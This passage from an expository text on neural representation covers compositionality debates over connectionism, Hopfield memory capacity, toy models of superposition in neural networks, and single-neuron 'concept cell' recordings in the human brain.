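Applying these weights to "John loves Mary" gives (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), the pattern for "Mary loves John". The weights depend only on the two roles, so they exchange agent and patient whoever the people are. They act much like a rule that applies to any expression of a certain form. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only a Classical machine could have such a rule. But the network makes the exchange without computing the list for John.

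The method needs many units to represent long thoughts. A sentence can itself fill a role, as in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", and each such embedding multiplies the number of units by the length of the role list. In our example, the four units become eight and then sixteen. A written sentence, by comparison, grows only by the added words.

### Parts that are present and parts that can be recovered

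Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products lack the kind of parts needed to explain why thought is systematic. Whenever a Classical machine writes "John loves Mary", it also writes "John", and that token can cause things to happen. In Smolensky's pattern, the list for John doesn't occur until a further multiplication extracts it. They argued that the list can't cause anything while it is absent.

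Van Gelder addressed the attack on connectionist models in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), and in 1990 he named the two kinds of structure. A representation has concatenative structure if its parts are physically present in it, as words are in a printed sentence. It has functional structure if reliable general procedures exist for building it from its parts and for recovering them. Printed sentences have both kinds of structure, but tensor products have only functional structure.

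An older example comes from mathematical logic, where a sentence can be encoded as a single number. Suppose John is 1, Mary is 2 and "loves" is 3, and these numbers are used in order as exponents of the first three primes. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1,350, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2² × 3³ × 5¹ = 540. The sentence can be recovered by factoring 1,350, but the number has no piece that means John. So a representation can have a definite structure without having its parts side by side.

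Van Gelder thought connectionists could accept that thoughts have structure without conceding that networks merely implement a language of thought. The distinction also fits his argument in *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic*, whose conclusion follows almost by definition if a symbolic expression must keep its parts separate. Other philosophers have replied that a language of thought never required its parts to lie side by side, in which case van Gelder had described a new kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to it.

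Whether recoverable parts can be causes is a substantive question. Causes don't always come in separate pieces. The air over an airfield has a single velocity, but a pilot can still explain why a plane drifted east by the eastward component of the wind. Similarly, nothing in the four units is a separate token of "John", but if we replace John with Bill in the agent role and leave the rest alone, the layer that exchanges the roles will put Bill in the patient role. The output depends on who the agent is, just as the symbolic description predicts.

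Recovering John and Mary from the pattern does not show that they are its parts, because the same four numbers can be divided in other ways. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the fillers (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4) produce the same pattern. The pattern alone gives no reason to prefer John and Mary to this pair, but we can prefer them because later weights, such as those that exchange agent and patient, operate on the agent and patient roles. So Fodor and McLaughlin were right that a recovered part may play no causal role, but wrong if they meant that it never does. Whether it does depends on how the rest of the network uses the pattern.

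### Many beliefs in the same weights

Another argument concerns what a network has learned, not what it is processing. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from the everyday view that beliefs have contents, that people can gain or lose them one at a time, and that one belief can cause an action while another plays no part. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau might believe both that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, but it makes sense to ask which one he used.

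To show how a network might fail to fit this view, they trained a small one to judge sixteen statements, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". They encoded each statement as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit, which had to give more than 0.9 for a true statement and less than 0.1 for a false one. It also generalised, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", though neither was in its training set.

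They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, a new fact would be a new node with its links. The weights of these two networks differed in many places, and no difference corresponded to the new fact, because every statement was stored across many weights that also stored other statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's knowledge of one fact caused a given answer. If human memory works like this, they said, beliefs as we normally think of them don't exist.

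Their claim was conditional, and they did not argue that human memory works like this. They quoted Haugeland's remark that "one man's ponens is another man's tollens". Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to conclude that such networks are poor models of memory.

The comparison of the two networks is weaker than it looks, because two networks trained separately can differ in many weights for reasons unrelated to the extra fact. A fairer test would be to start from the first network and look for the smallest change that adds "Fish have eggs" and leaves the other answers alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a hidden code with a separate state for each fact might exist, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to critics to show that this was likely.

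The philosopher Andy Clark thought they had looked for beliefs at the wrong level of description. Networks with different weights can still group their inputs in similar ways. The standard example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Versions that began with different weights all came to separate vowels from consonants in their hidden activations. On this view, two networks that both encode the fact that dogs have fur could have something in common that isn't visible in a list of their weights.

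Ramsey and colleagues had already considered a related proposal, that a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units, such as the distinctive pattern that their first network's four hidden units took on when it received "Dogs have fur". They objected that the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people believe that kangaroos are marsupials even when they aren't thinking about it. If the belief is instead a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, it is hard to say that one disposition was active while another was inactive, because they all depend on the same weights.

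Clark called his own position "dog-legged realism", and Stich, in his reply, discussed counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. One possible test of whether Clouseau's belief about the hotel caused his inference is whether he would have drawn it without that belief. This test can fail when there is a backup cause. In another example from the 1990 paper, Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail there, and would have gone for that reason if she had not wanted to talk to him. Her wish to talk to him is still the actual cause. To tell a cause from a backup, we have to know something about the process between the mental state and its supposed effect.

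In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a model as a counterexample to the idea that, if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too. Ramsey replied that the parts of their model that acted separately were not truly distributed.

The tensor product numbers give a simpler example. Suppose the four entries (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) are now weights that store two associations: the agent cue retrieves John, and the patient cue retrieves Mary. Every weight helps to store both associations, but only the John association is active when the agent cue comes in. The Mary association contributes exactly zero because the cues are at right angles. Erasing it changes the weights to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and the network still outputs (1, 1) when given the agent cue.

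So shared storage doesn't by itself rule out separate causes. But when the cues overlap, each memory affects the response to the other's cue, and a trained network with hidden units may have no neat division between memories. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how far facts can be separated in the weights, and the answer could differ between networks or between facts.

### What trained networks have done

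Designing a structured pattern did not show that a network could learn one. By the mid-1990s several researchers had proposed models in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether these models met the challenge.

Researchers later tested networks on particular combinations held back during training. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned "jump" by itself and "twice" with other verbs nearly always failed on "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted roughly this failure, since they held that people who know both words can understand the phrase but that networks have no built-in reason to do the same.

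In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported much better results with a different kind of training. They trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own meanings, so it had to work out each new language from a few examples. On new languages, it did about as well as people and made some of the same mistakes. It still failed on tests that required longer outputs than it had seen or unfamiliar sentence structures. The network was a standard transformer, the design behind language models, with no symbol system built in. This shows that a network can become systematic through practice, though this one did so only for the kinds of combination it had practised.

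In 2025, two groups of researchers examined networks' internal workings as well as their answers. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, so finding an answer could require following a chain of up to four steps. The network guessed at first, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and eventually learned a general method. The researchers altered its activations and found that it used them as a kind of memory with addresses, and passed values from one position to another. Yang and colleagues studied how a large language model completes patterns such as ABA with new words. They found components that turned words into abstract variables, others that continued the pattern among the variables, and others that turned the result back into words.

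*The AI Compositionality Debate* describes how language models have revived the old dilemma. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who worked on the variable study, argued in a talk at the Australian National University that recent evidence from deep learning shows the dilemma to be a false choice. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that a network with addresses and variables has learned to implement a symbol system, which was one of the two options they allowed.

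That reply has some force, but it makes the second option much less damaging than it once seemed. Nobody wrote the rules for these networks, so explaining how the rules arose requires describing the weights and training. The symbolic description may also be only approximately true. Smolensky compared symbolic theories to classical mechanics, which works well over a wide range although quantum mechanics is more exact. If a trained network follows a rule on familiar cases but departs from it on longer ones, the symbolic description alone won't explain the departures. The experiments have not shown that a network's design guarantees systematic thought, as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. The transformer that learned to follow chains of variables first used a shortcut, though its design never changed.

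### What the arguments mean for inspection and explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument mainly threatens explanation, rather than inspection. Their connectionist machine has a node for "A and B" that is easy to find, but the node's label doesn't explain why the machine then infers A. If a network really had no meaningful parts, researchers could still inspect it, but the work would be very laborious because they would have to identify each thought from scratch. If the network instead implements a symbol system, it contains symbols to look for, and the argument threatens neither inspection nor explanation.

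The dispute about recoverable parts also doesn't affect whether researchers can inspect a representation, since anyone who knows the role lists can read John from the four units. It does threaten explanations that rely only on such readings, because the network may not use what the researcher recovered. Van Gelder's claim that distributed representations are non-symbolic threatens neither inspection nor these explanations, because a pattern can be non-symbolic in his sense and still be readable.

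Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument poses the most serious problem for inspecting a network, but only for knowledge stored in weights. Their own network had a distinctive pattern of hidden-unit activity for "Dogs have fur", which a researcher could record. If they are right about the weights, we can't locate a stored fact in them or explain an answer by saying which stored fact produced it.

*Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of Ramsey's later book *Representation Reconsidered*, argues more generally that representations have a real explanatory role in symbolic theories but mostly not in the newer ones, where "representation" often means little more than an inner state that has effects. On this view, a researcher who finds a unit that responds to dogs must also show that the rest of the network uses its activity as information about dogs to establish that the unit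 represents them.

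## Mathematics and small networks: storing more concepts than units

In the tensor product example, two associations shared the same weights without interfering because their cues were at right angles. But a space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to each other, so if a layer of m units represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The interference depends on how large the overlaps are and how many features are active at once, both of which we can calculate.

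### Nearly perpendicular directions

We can measure the overlap of two directions of length one by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. The overlap is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose we choose directions at random by making each of their m entries either 1/√m or −1/√m. The overlap of two such directions is a sum of m terms, each 1/m or −1/m. These terms mostly cancel, so the overlap is typically about 1/√m in size, which is 0.5 in four dimensions, 0.1 in a hundred and 0.01 in ten thousand.

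Large overlaps are very unlikely. The probability that two of these directions overlap by ε or more, positively or negatively, is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs among n directions, so the expected number of pairs that overlap this much is at most about n² exp(−mε²/2). For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, this number is below one even with 20,000 directions. So 1,000 dimensions have room for at least 20,000 directions, with every pair within 12 degrees of perpendicular. For 2,000 dimensions, the same calculation gives 400 million directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this exponential growth to explain how a network might represent more features than it has units.

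The overlaps still cause interference. Reading a feature with a weighted sum, using the feature's direction as the weights, gives the feature's own value plus a contribution from every other active feature that overlaps with it. If k other features with random directions in m dimensions are fully active, their contributions typically add up to about √(k/m). In 1,000 dimensions, ten other active features produce an error of about 0.1, while a thousand produce an error of about 1, as large as the signal. A network can therefore store a huge number of features if only a few are active at a time.

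### Memories in a Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, made an early calculation of this kind for memories stored in weights. In his network, every unit is either on or off and connects to every other unit. To store a pattern, he raised the weight between two units if they had the same state in the pattern and lowered it if they had different states. To recall the pattern, the network starts from a partial or damaged version, and each unit switches on or off according to its weighted input until no unit changes.

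Every other stored pattern adds noise to this input. With N units and n patterns, the correct pattern pushes each unit the right way with an average strength of N/2, and the noise is about √((n − 1)N/2). For 100 units and ten patterns, the push is 50 and the noise is 21, so slightly under 1 percent of units get the wrong input. Hopfield calculated that about 40 percent of the patterns should then have no errors, but in his simulations 60 percent had none.

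With five patterns, the network almost always recalled them exactly. With fifteen, about half the patterns settled into states with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest settled into quite different states. Hopfield concluded that a network can store about 0.15N patterns before errors in recall become severe. Adding many more makes all the patterns irretrievable, including the old ones.

Later work lowered the figure to about 0.138N. This applies to very large networks that set their weights by Hopfield's rule (a Hebbian rule), store random patterns in which each unit is equally likely to be on or off, and are allowed a small proportion of errors. For perfect recall, the capacity is only about N/(2 ln N), as Stojnic (2024) explains in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*. A network of 1,000 units could store about 138 patterns with small errors, or about 72 without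 any. The 0.138 figure originally came from methods in statistical physics that fall short of a proof, and the proven lower bound Stojnic cites is 0.113.

Other rules for setting the weights give different capacities. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes one that removes the interference between patterns and raises the limit to N patterns, even if they are correlated. Some modern variants can store exponentially many patterns, but *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) notes that this requires the patterns to be far enough apart, since patterns that are too similar can merge.

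Hopfield's original network holds fewer memories than it has units, while the previous calculation gave millions of directions. The two results are compatible because each memory is a whole pattern, and recalling it means getting nearly all N units right, whereas a feature is a single number that rarely interferes with anything if it is usually zero.

### A network that learns to share dimensions

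The geometry shows that there is room for extra features, but not that training would make use of it. To find out, Elhage and colleagues, who mostly worked at the AI company Anthropic, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The list x contains n features. A table of weights, W, turns it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The transpose W′, which is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, turns these back into n numbers. The network then adds a constant to each, its bias, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is

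x′ = ReLU(W′Wx + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and W′W lists how much each pair of directions overlaps.

The researchers invented the data, so they knew what the features were. Each feature was zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the network to reduce the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by a number for that feature's importance. One experiment used twenty features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before.

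Without the ReLU, the network always represented the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. With the ReLU, it did the same if every feature was always active. But as the features became sparser, the network began to fit two features into one dimension by giving them opposite directions. It did this first with the less important features, and at high sparsity it put all the features in superposition.

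The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile because it removes some of the interference. If two features have opposite directions and only one is active, the reading for the other is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive errors. Hopfield had drawn a similar contrast between his network and purely linear memories. Given a mixture of two cues, a linear memory returns a mixture of the two answers, while his network would usually settle on the answer to the stronger cue.

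The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop either feature or give them opposite directions. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, so p = 1 − S, and suppose the second feature is I times as important as the first, where I is at most 1. If the network drops the second feature and always guesses its average value, the expected loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4).

If the features share the dimension and the bias is zero, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected loss is

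p²(1 + I)/6.

Sharing is better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For two equally important features, sharing is better if each is active less than 57 percent of the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16 percent.

Elhage and colleagues compared losses in this way and trained ten networks at each of many settings. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature was active from 1 to 100 percent. The trained networks switched abruptly between the three solutions, much as the calculation predicted. When features were dense, the network used the dimension for the more important one and dropped the other, but when they were sparse, the two shared it.

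In these first networks, individual hidden units have no special role, because rotating the hidden activations, as in the cat and dog example, gives an equivalent network if the weights rotate too. The researchers therefore tried a version that applies a ReLU to each hidden unit, which makes features more likely to line up with individual units. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. When features were active at least half the time, each unit represented one feature. When they were active between 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features each had their own unit, and the next three shared the remaining two. At 4 percent or less, a pair of units represented each feature, and every unit helped represent several features.

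So networks with the same design can learn local representations, distributed ones, or a mixture, depending on how sparse the features are. These results came from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, although typical runs were often similar. The hidden ReLU did not help with the task, and a network that could bypass it would learn to do so.

### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features, each active 5 percent of the time, were stored in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon. We can number them 1 to 5 in order around it. If each direction has length one, neighbours, which are 72 degrees apart, overlap by 0.31, and features two steps apart, at 144 degrees, overlap by −0.81. Suppose every bias is −0.31, just enough to cancel the interference from one neighbour.

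| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 active, before bias and ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Feature 1 active, output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 active, before bias and ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Features 1 and 3 active, output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is fully active, it correctly appears in the output, but at 0.69 instead of 1. When features 1 and 3 are both fully active, neither appears in the output, and feature 2 appears even though it is inactive.

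Changing the bias can't repair this. The directions for features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction for feature 2, so activating both features produces the same two hidden activations as activating feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62. Any later computation in the network would therefore give the same result in both cases.

The trained networks used slightly longer directions to make up for the negative bias. For example, with a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature comes out as 0.99. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the network still outputs only feature 2, which is absent, now at 0.44.

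Sparsity matters because it makes such combinations rare. If each feature is either fully on or off, there are 32 possible combinations, and the pentagon's output is correct for 16 of them: those with no active features, one active feature, or two or three in a row around the pentagon. If each feature is on half the time, all 32 combinations are equally likely, so the output is wrong half the time. If each feature is on 5 percent of the time, the output is wrong for only about 1 percent of inputs.

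### Composition and superposition

The pentagon also helps explain why Olah saw a trade-off between composition, in which features combine, and superposition, in which they share space. In the 2023 note, Olah compares the number of situations a code has to represent with the number of patterns available. A set of m on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns, which is enough for 2ᵐ items if only one occurs at a time. But if n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't be larger than m.

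Most real features are somewhere in between. An object can be both red and square, but a scene rarely contains hundreds of kinds of object at once. Sparsity, on this view, limits composition. Many possible combinations hardly ever occur, so a network can reuse the space they would have taken for other features.

If each feature has its own independent direction, as in the eight-unit code for coloured shapes, we can read any feature without knowing which others are active. But in the pentagon, how well we can read feature 1 depends on whether feature 3 is also active.

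A network can use both strategies. Olah describes a code, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which two active units together mean green and two others mean square. The colours share one group of units and the shapes share another, so any colour can combine with any shape. The code works well because a simple object normally has only one colour and one shape, so features that share units rarely occur together.

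Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn arrangements with the same advantage. The networks tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together, and perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together. When there wasn't enough room for both features of a pair that always occurred together, the network sometimes stored a single direction for their combination, so someone inspecting it would find one feature where the data contained two.

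### Computing with overlapping features

So far the networks have only stored features and recovered them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute absolute values (the absolute value of both 3 and −3 is 3). This normally takes two units per feature, because the absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They found that networks could put these two-unit circuits in superposition as well.

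Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that takes m features and computes, for every pair, whether both are active. The number of units it needs grows roughly as m to the power of two thirds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With eight times as many features, there are about 64 times as many pairs, but the network needs only about four times as many units. Small errors would accumulate over many layers, so the researchers added layers that correct these errors. A network of width d can then imitate a circuit with a width of about d to the power of 1.5, provided few features are active at a time.

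A network can still store more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, n units can compute at most about n²/log n features. Doubling the number of units therefore roughly quadruples the number of features they can compute, whereas it can square the number they can represent. The limit comes from the parameters needed to specify which operations a network should perform. This is consistent with the result about pairs, because a network that computes every pair doesn't need to specify which ones to compute.

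*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's near-quadratic capacity to a threshold after each stage. The threshold restores slightly wrong values to exact zeros and ones, whereas Hänni and colleagues' design gives only approximate readings.

These results describe designs and limits, and a trained network may work differently. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer units than output features. But *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that counting dimensions doesn't identify the mechanism, since several mechanisms can give the same count. Average error rates can also be misleading. In principle, a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs.

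### Superposition and the size of language models

If interference limits what a network can represent, wider networks should make fewer errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others. They adjusted the training procedure to control how many features the network represented.

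When the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, most of its loss came from the features it left out. How quickly the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should be roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the width. For example, if α is 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by about 29 percent.

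When the network represented all the features in superposition, the loss came from their overlaps and depended on the square of each one. In a network of width m, typical overlaps are about 1/√m, so their squares are about 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halved the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies, except when a few features were much more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and the weights leading to its output unit as its direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

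The overlaps are weaker evidence than they may seem. More than 50,000 tokens share a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so this result alone doesn't show that training arranged the tokens' directions cleverly. The tokens at the output are also not necessarily the concepts a model uses in its middle layers.

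The fall in loss is more informative, but it could have other causes. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how much of the improvement came from depth. They argued that depth and width should contribute similar amounts in the models they studied. Superposition is therefore plausibly part of the reason larger models perform better, but the evidence doesn't rule out other explanations.

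### From toy networks to large models

The toy experiments prove that superposition can arise from ordinary training, and they identify conditions that favour it. They also show why a unit that responds to several unrelated things may be part of an orderly code. But such a unit doesn't prove superposition, because a rotated local code also has units like that.

The results are hard to apply to a large model mainly because nobody has a list of its features. In the toy networks, the researchers chose the features and could check whether the output was right. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate overlapping features, must learn the list from the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on which features we count, how much error we accept and what kind of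 decoder we allow. The survey also discusses whether superposition is a true description of trained models or just a useful one.

The features in the experiments were mostly independent and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues expected real features to be correlated and to vary in importance and sparsity, all of which distorts neat shapes such as pentagons. They thought there was a good chance that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

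An attacker can exploit interference between features by making small changes to many of them that together alter the reading of another. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. In an experiment with artificial data reported in the survey, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed against a network with exactly as many dimensions as features. To give a language model the same protection, its designers would have to know how many features it represents.

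## Recordings from single neurons and units

Researchers have no full list of the features that a brain or a large network represents, so they usually present many inputs, record the activity of a neuron or unit, and look for similarities among the inputs that excite it.

A recording of this kind shows selectivity, meaning that the unit responded to some of the tested inputs and not to others. It doesn't show how the unit would respond to untested inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 10,000 things a person can recognise, and a researcher tests 100 of the 10,000 at random. The neuron has a 37 percent chance of responding to exactly one of those tested, in which case it will look as if it represents only that thing.

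A recording also does not show that the rest of the system uses the unit's activity. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* argues that even very selective neurons may play no part in recognition. Only experiments that remove or alter these neurons can test whether they do.

### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known recordings of this kind come from patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began, and fine wires on the electrodes could also record the activity of individual cells. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight such patients. The wires were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory.

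Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing whose picture had excited at least one cell. A typical session had 89 pictures covering 14 people or things, and each picture appeared six times for one second. A cell's firing counted as a response only if it exceeded the cell's resting average by five standard deviations.

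Over 21 sessions the researchers recorded 993 "units", meaning sources of electrical pulses near a wire. Of these, 343 were probably single neurons, and the other 650 may each have combined pulses from several neurons. Only 132 of the 993 units responded to any picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

One of the 51 responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures in the session. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. These stimuli share no simple visual feature. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its activity matched the patient's identification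 of the building.

Popular accounts linked these results to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that represents one's grandmother and nothing else. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that interpretation for three reasons. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The researchers had tested only a tiny fraction of the things the patients could recognise. And if each cell had one preferred item among thousands, the researchers would have been very lucky to find so many of those items with fewer than a hundred pictures.

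Some double responses may be artifacts of the recording method. Quian Quiroga and colleagues' supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, describes a unit that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant, among other images. The same wire also recorded the Aniston unit. If the software had failed to separate the two units' pulses, the researchers would have reported one unit that responded to both celebrities.

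### How many things such a cell responds to

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things a cell responds to from how rarely the recorded cells responded. If a cell responds to a fraction a of all the things a person can recognise, the probability that it responds to r out of n randomly chosen pictures is

C × aʳ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʳ,

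where C is the number of ways to choose r pictures from n. The researchers extended this reasoning to many cells recorded at once, then worked backwards to find which values of a best fitted their data on 1,425 units from 11 patients.

Their average estimate was 0.54 percent. Assuming that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, they concluded that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the region, a typical picture would activate about five million. Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raised the estimate to 1.2 percent.

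Waydo and colleagues considered even the lower figure an upper bound. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent during a session, so researchers don't count them, and the patients saw mainly familiar things, which may excite more cells. The cells might also signal that something is familiar or recent, rather than what it is. In that case, each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the patient is keeping track of in memory.

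The estimate also assumed that all the cells were equally selective. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that this assumption fitted later recordings very badly. For the hippocampus, the part of the region where the Aniston cell was, a model with two groups of cells fitted well. In this model, 7 percent of cells each respond to 2.6 percent of stimuli, and the other 93 percent each respond to 0.1 percent. If people recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, a cell in the small group responds to between 260 and 780 of them, and a cell in the large group to between 10 and 30.

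As a result, the cells that researchers notice are unrepresentative. In a session with 100 pictures, a cell from the small group has a 93 percent chance of responding to at least one, compared with under 10 percent for a cell from the large group. So the small group makes up 7 percent of the cells but about two fifths of those that respond.

Magyar and Collins wrote that a direct test for cells that respond to only one concept "appears impossible", because researchers would have to show a patient a large share of everything the patient knows. More recent recordings have the same limitation. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the written name. The paper notes that the silent neurons might have responded if the pictures had included their preferred concept.

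If either set of estimates is roughly right, the cells form a distributed code under the 1986 definition, though a sparse one, with only a small proportion of cells active at a time.

### The dispute over local coding in the brain

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thought researchers had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, Bowers (2009) reviewed several single-cell studies and argued that they do not support distributed representation. On his account, a representation can be local even if several cells represent the same concept, like the ten grandmother units in an earlier example.

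Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed representations. They agreed that distributed theories faced challenges, but did not think highly selective neurons favoured local theories. A simple example supports them. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and represents each item by turning on a different set of five. Each unit then takes part in about one item in 200. If a researcher tests 100 items, a unit will most often respond to none of them, and next most often to exactly one, even though the code is fully distributed under the 1986 definition.

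Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together. But, like Plaut and McClelland, they held that a cell is local only if it responds to a single class of stimulus. The information systems researcher Asim Roy rejected this requirement in *A theory of the brain* (2012). He argued that a cell is local if its activity has a meaning without reference to other cells. In the model of reading, for instance, a letter unit responds to many words but still represents one letter.

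As evidence, Roy cited a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues, in which patients saw two overlapping pictures and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the pictures based on the firing of four neurons, each of which had earlier responded to one of four images. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. Roy concluded that the firing of one cell identified what the patient was thinking about. However, the computer only had to choose between two known pictures by comparing the cells' firing rates. Its success doesn't show what a cell's activity means when the patient could be thinking about anything.

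Roy's definition also makes local coding hard to refute, because with enough ingenuity we can find a label for almost any pair of stimuli after seeing the responses. He mentions a neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, which we could label "famous towers", and another that responded to a spider and a snake, which we could label "frightening animals". According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so perhaps it represented the series. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a cell that responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey and, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A better test is to fix the label first and use it to predict how the cell will respond to new inputs.

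Recent research focuses more on what selective cells respond to than on whether one cell can represent one person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory features, and that a full memory combines their activity with sensory detail held in the neocortex. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, challenge this view with evidence that single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus encode faces by their visual features. Such a cell might respond to several people who look alike. But facial features can't explain a response to a written name, so the two accounts may describe different cells.

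The brain may encode broad categories differently from individuals. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* describes 721 neurons from 24 people and concludes that the code for five visual categories is distributed across groups of neurons. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the grandmother cell theory never succeeded, though the idea keeps coming back. Overall, the recordings fit a sparse distributed code better than a strictly local one, but they can't rule out that some cells are local.

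### Network Dissection

Artificial networks are much easier to record from, because researchers can read every activation exactly and present as many inputs as they like. They can also rotate the activations, as in the cat and dog example, to test whether the units are special or any other set of axes would do as well.

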